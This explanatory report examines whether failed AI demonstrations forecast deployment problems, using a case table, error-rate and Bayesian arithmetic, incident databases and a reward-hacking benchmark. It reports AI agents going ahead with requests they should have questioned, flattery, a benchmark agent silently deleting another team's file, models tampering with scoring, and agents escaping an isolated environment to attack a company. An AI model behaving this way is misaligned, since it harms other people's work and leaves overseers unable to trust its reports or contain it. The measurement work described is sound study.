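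Agent failures had a related cause, though the evidence for this is weaker than for search or chat. In the shop and on the web, Claude went ahead with requests that a sensible employee would have refused or asked somebody about. Anthropic found the web cases in its own tests and internal use, so we can't infer from them how often customers' agents do the same.

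## How well demonstration failures forecast deployment problems

Doctors, journalists and crash investigators traced problems in deployed AI systems to several causes that resemble those of earlier failed demonstrations. Such resemblances are easy to find afterwards, so a failed demonstration counts here as forecasting a deployment problem only if a post-mortem named a cause before deployment and an independent source later documented the same cause in a deployed system. If the demonstration was a product's launch, the deployed system must be a later version or another product, because the public was already using the one that failed.

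"Related" means a similar weakness appeared in another form. "No" means that later evidence pointed to a different cause or that the named cause was no longer present. "Unknown" means nobody has published enough to tell.

| Case | Named cause | Recurrence | Source type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's 44th move, 1997 | Bug that chose a random move | No | Builders' explanation |
| First desert race, 2004 | Laser scanners that read one line at a time | No | Later contest |
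| MIT–Cornell collision, 2007 | Slow cars treated as static objects | Related | Official investigation |
| Watson's "Toronto", 2011 | Low weight for category titles | No | Hospital studies, press report |
| Robot falls, 2015 | Operator errors, bugs, broken hardware | Unknown | None |
| AlphaGo's lost game, 2016 | Too few similar positions in training | Related | Controlled experiments |
| Tay, 2016 | Attack on an undisclosed weakness | Unknown | None |
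| Inverness camera, 2020 | Head that looked like the ball | Unknown | None |
| Roborace crash, 2020 | Invalid steering value | Unknown | None |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Very long conversations | Related | Company statement |
| Gemini's historical pictures, 2024 | Tuning for diversity applied too widely | Unknown | None |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Satire, too few serious pages | Related | Product audit |
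| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Reward based on users' ratings | Related | Controlled experiments |
| Claudius's shop, 2025 | Training to be helpful | Related | Company statement |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Outdated instruction | Unknown | None |
| Meta's glasses, 2025 | Overloaded server, timing bug | Unknown | None |
| Computex robot, 2026 | Lost connection | Unknown | None |

Demonstration failures forecast deployment problems in none of the nine cases with a known outcome if the two causes must be the same, and in six if related causes count. The evidence for two of those six, Bing and Claudius, comes from AI companies describing their own products. Excluding them leaves four cases out of seven.

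The score also depends on how specifically a post-mortem describes the cause. MIT's lane-drawing bug was so specific that another company's software could hardly have repeated it. "The system met a rare case" would describe half the entries in the table, but engineers couldn't act on it. The most useful findings fall between these extremes, such as MIT's finding that its software could lose an object's history. That was specific enough to test for and general enough to apply to Uber's software ten years later.

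### False alarms and misses

Fifteen driverless vehicles set out to cross the Mojave Desert on 13 March 2004 for a $1 million prize from DARPA. The one that went farthest covered about 7 of the 142 miles, as DARPA (2006) reported to Congress. It went off course on a mountain switchback and got stuck, and the rubber on its front wheels caught fire.

*2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004) reviews the results team by team. John Nagle belonged to Team Overbot, which did not race that day. He lists eight of the 15 entrants at zero miles, including two that withdrew. One vehicle's brakes locked in the start area, and another team's operator forgot to switch on the gyro that balanced its vehicle. Because these vehicles never reached the desert, their ordinary faults revealed almost nothing about driving in one.

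Every vehicle with laser rangefinders used line scanners, which measure one thin strip of ground at a time, so the software had to piece the terrain together while the vehicle moved. Nagle also predicted that "line scanners aren't going to solve this problem" and concluded that a 3D scanner was necessary. He thought his own team's original design would probably have beaten everyone.

DARPA (2014) says it announced a second race one day after the first. The race took place nearly 19 months later, on 8 October 2005, and five of the 23 finalists completed the 132-mile course. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, used line scanners. Overbot competed in the qualifying event but did not reach the race. All but two of the finalists travelled at least 8 miles, further than anyone had in 2004, though on a different route.

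Anyone who took the 2004 race as proof that driverless cars were decades from crossing a desert was therefore wrong. The teams used the time before the 2005 race to test. Carnegie Mellon's two robots drove more than 3,500 km of desert trails, over 16 times the length of the course, before finishing second and third (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2006, *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*).

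DARPA had also chosen the finalists in stages. Its staff watched videos from 136 teams and visited 118 of them to see each vehicle drive a 200-metre course three times. Then 43 teams spent eight days at a speedway, on a course with a narrow gate and a tunnel that blocked GPS. DARPA reported that the scores at each stage correlated with how far the vehicles later got in the desert. The correlation still left room for large errors. Mojavaton, the first vehicle to try the speedway course, completed it but drove only 23 miles in the race. Even so, these repeated, modest tests predicted the 2005 result better than the failure of 2004 did.

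The scoring rule covers only failed demonstrations, so it leaves out misses, in which a successful demonstration preceded a troubled product. Tesla's 2016 video showed a clean drive that customers' cars could not repeat. Watson's victory likewise did not predict its later trouble with cancer treatment.

### What one error or one clean run can establish

If a system gets a proportion p of its answers wrong, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n answers is

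1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system with a 1% error rate has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 questions, the number of ordinary clues in a full game of *Jeopardy!*. With a 5% error rate, the chance is 95%. An audience that sees a mistake therefore learns little about the system's error rate, because the worse system is only about twice as likely to make one.

A clean run separates the two systems much better. The 1% system gets through 60 questions without an error 55% of the time, and the 5% system does so less than 5% of the time, a ratio of about 12. This comparison holds only if the organizers commit to showing the run before they know how it will go, which Tesla did not do.

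Even an honest demonstration without errors only puts an upper limit on the system's likely error rate. After n trials without an error, that limit is about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p. Sixty correct answers in a row are therefore compatible with a 5% error rate, and a company that wants to show a rate below 1% needs about 300 trials without an error.

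By the same formula, zero exact recurrences in the table's nine known cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%. That bound assumes the nine are a random sample of failed demonstrations, which they are not.

### Why a repeated failure is stronger evidence

An unexplained slip could come from a persistent weakness or from something that will not happen again. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a persistent weakness after a new test:

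new odds = old odds × P(result if there is a weakness) / P(result if there is none)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five demonstration failures comes from a persistent weakness, so the odds of a weakness are 1 to 4. Engineers then test the system on a similar input. A system with the weakness fails on 60% of such inputs, and one without it fails on 2%. If the system fails, the odds rise by a factor of 30, to 7.5 to 1, and the probability of a weakness rises from 20% to 88%. A second failure on another similar input raises it above 99%. If the system passes the first retest instead, the probability drops to about 9%.

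Talos's trouble with slow cars deserves more weight than Watson's answer "Toronto" because Talos misjudged three different robots in one race. Nobody outside IBM could give Watson a dozen more clues with literal category titles to see whether it would repeat its mistake.

A repeated failure must also come from a fresh trial to count as new evidence. Mark Zuckerberg's four failed attempts to take a video call on stage had a single cause, so they count as one observation. Repetition does not show where the cause lies, so engineers still need the four-question test for ordinary faults.

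A real weakness may not cause problems in deployment, because it has to survive until release and users have to create the conditions that trigger it. If the probability of a weakness is 88%, and each of those two steps has a 50% chance, the probability of a deployment problem is 22%.

### Selection, hindsight and repairs

Almost nobody writes a post-mortem of an uneventful launch, so it is impossible to calculate how much a failed demonstration raises the risk of deployment problems. Suppose 20 of 200 demonstrations fail, and 8 of those 20 lead to troubled products, as do 72 of the 180 that succeed. The rate is 40% in both groups, so a failed demonstration doesn't help predict a troubled product. But a writer who collected only those eight cases would seem to have convincing evidence that it does.

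The table is a biased sample because it includes only failures that became famous, and some became more famous because of what followed. Watson's answer of "Toronto" on *Jeopardy!* might interest fewer people today if Watson for Oncology had succeeded.

Hindsight makes the links look stronger still. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He didn't tell some participants how the war had ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened. Participants rated the outcome they had been told as more probable, and the facts that fitted it as more relevant. The effect remained when they were asked to answer as if they did not know the ending.

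In 2008, MIT's lost-car incident was one problem among many in a long paper, and most of the others have no known counterpart on public roads. A reader who knows about the death in Tempe can easily pick out the incident and call it a warning. Nagle's forecast failed, but it is more valuable as evidence because he dated it June 2004, so nobody can adjust it to fit the race of 2005.

Repairs create the opposite error, because a good post-mortem may lead engineers to fix the problem it forecast, and scorers then mark the case "no" or "unknown". If flattery had disappeared after OpenAI began testing for it, a strict scorer would have recorded a failed forecast. It is fairer to treat the forecast as applying only if the problem isn't repaired, and to check separately whether the company changed anything relevant. Running the old version under the new conditions would be better still, but usually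 only the company can do that.

### What incident databases record about causes

A larger collection of cases could reduce the dependence on famous ones. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which includes the entry on the Inverness camera, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) described it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A similar OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

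These totals do not measure how often AI fails. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count depends on how often harm occurs, how widely people use a system, and how readily they report harm. A harm must pass six filters to become an entry. Someone must notice it, recognize AI as the cause, and make a record that reaches a person willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would be entered.

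The databases over-represent the kind of failure that is already famous, which limits their use as a correction to the table. An American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral is very likely to get an entry, while a credit-scoring program that penalizes certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country is not. Sean McGregor, one of the researchers making this criticism, works for the organization that maintains the AIID.

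Entries also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few described large numbers of users. The OECD monitor, by contrast, can count one event more than once. It groups news articles in a four-day window, so a follow-up a week later may count as a new event.

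There is less information about causes. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the AIID treats causes as an optional field. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the labels meant for that field, which include "insufficient training data" and "concept drift", a change that makes a learned pattern out of date. These two labels roughly correspond to rare cases and distribution shift. If editors could apply them reliably to every entry, researchers could use the database to count how many recorded incidents were failures to generalize.

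The main obstacle is limited access to companies' internal records. Most entries come from news articles, and journalists seldom see a company's logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and cites work in which language models infer candidate causes from incident reports. A model can suggest causes to check, but it cannot recover facts missing from the reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of biased training feedback, which might come from a company's instructions to its human raters. Outsiders would need to see those instructions to find out.

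Under a draft of the European Union's code of practice, AI companies would send the authorities a root-cause analysis after a serious incident. These analyses could provide much better evidence, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU law does not require anyone to combine or publish them.

The AIID has a category close to recurrence. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines an incident "variant" as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an earlier one, and proposes software that links new reports to existing incidents by similarity in meaning. Such software can quickly find possible variants, but an engineer would still have to compare the causes.

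### Testing many scenarios instead of one

Systematic testing avoids some of these problems, because testers choose the tasks before they know which ones a system will fail. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work.

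Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios:

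| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A single demonstration would often have hidden these differences. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash would have had a 37% chance of behaving honestly in one run of a randomly chosen scenario. An audience that saw one honest run each from it and GPT-6.2 Astra would have had no reason to prefer either model.

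Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its rank among the models with similar rates is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Repeating the same scenarios would help only a little, and new ones would add more information, because a model that cheats once in a given situation is likely to cheat there again.

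Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. This guards against developers fixing the published examples without fixing the underlying weakness, but it also means outsiders can't check the private items for mistakes. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Faisal, it says it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

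Detecting the cheating is another source of error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read whole test runs and flag any with rule violations. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

How often a model cheats in chosen scenarios also doesn't show how often it cheats in daily use. OpenAI tries to narrow that gap by making its tests resemble real work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and another on whether the model would exploit a decoy during difficult problems from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on that benchmark had escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By the time it published the system card in September, OpenAI had a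 repeatable test using the same benchmark.

Nobody can yet check Gray Swan's ranking against a comparable record from deployed agents. The closest public collection is *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a website by Reward Hacking in the Wild with 3,607 user reports. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, putting 43% under overeagerness and 6% under reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and many come from sites popular with programmers. A proper check would also need the number of tasks each model had performed.
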